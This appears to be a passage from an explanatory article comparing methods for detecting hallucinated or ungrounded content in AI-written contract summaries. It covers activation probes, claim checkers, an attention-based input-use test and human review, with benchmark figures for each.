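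Rathmayr and colleagues took another approach, training a probe (a simple classifier) on the internal activations of a separate open model as it read the source, the question and the finished response. This works even when a commercial model wrote the response. They tested the probe on 2,700 responses, alongside the claim checker MiniCheck and LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported passages.

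| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | – |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on a 3-billion-parameter model | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| 14-billion-parameter probe and LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms or more |

The probes take 198 milliseconds per response, or about 33 minutes for 10,000 responses on the researchers' hardware, so checking every summary is practical. But they did worst on summaries, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838. They can also process at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so a long contract would have to be split. Training them required 15,090 responses labelled by people, although the researchers have released the trained probes.

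Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. However, the training labels came from web searches, so the probes learned to detect whether a detail was true, not whether it came from a particular document. They could fail to flag a true detail that the contract doesn't contain.

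Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, is closer to a test of input use. It measures a model's attention to each part of the prompt as it generates the output, and estimates whether that part affected the output. When set to wrongly flag about 1% of used inputs as unused, it correctly identified 44% to 66% of the unused ones. Even at those rates, if 1% of 10,000 contracts went unused, Sightline would raise 44 to 66 true alarms and about 99 false ones. An input also counts as used if the model copied only a name from it.

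### Errors that don't repeat

Comparing outputs can miss a single ungrounded summary among 9,999 sound ones, because it has no duplicates and hardly changes a daily average. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. Looking up each citation would have exposed them, but comparing the brief with other briefs wouldn't have, because each invented case was different.

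Matching summaries to contracts can catch a single summary of the wrong contract, and searching for values can catch a single invented price. Neither check is likely to detect that a summary says a supplier "must" repair a lift within a day when the contract says it "may". The summary has the right names, dates and vocabulary, so only comparing the sentence with the clause will reveal the mistake.

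The baseline may already include failures, so the operator should have people check a random sample of summaries against their contracts before relying on change detection. If one wrong summary could cause serious harm, people should check every summary against its contract before anyone acts on it.
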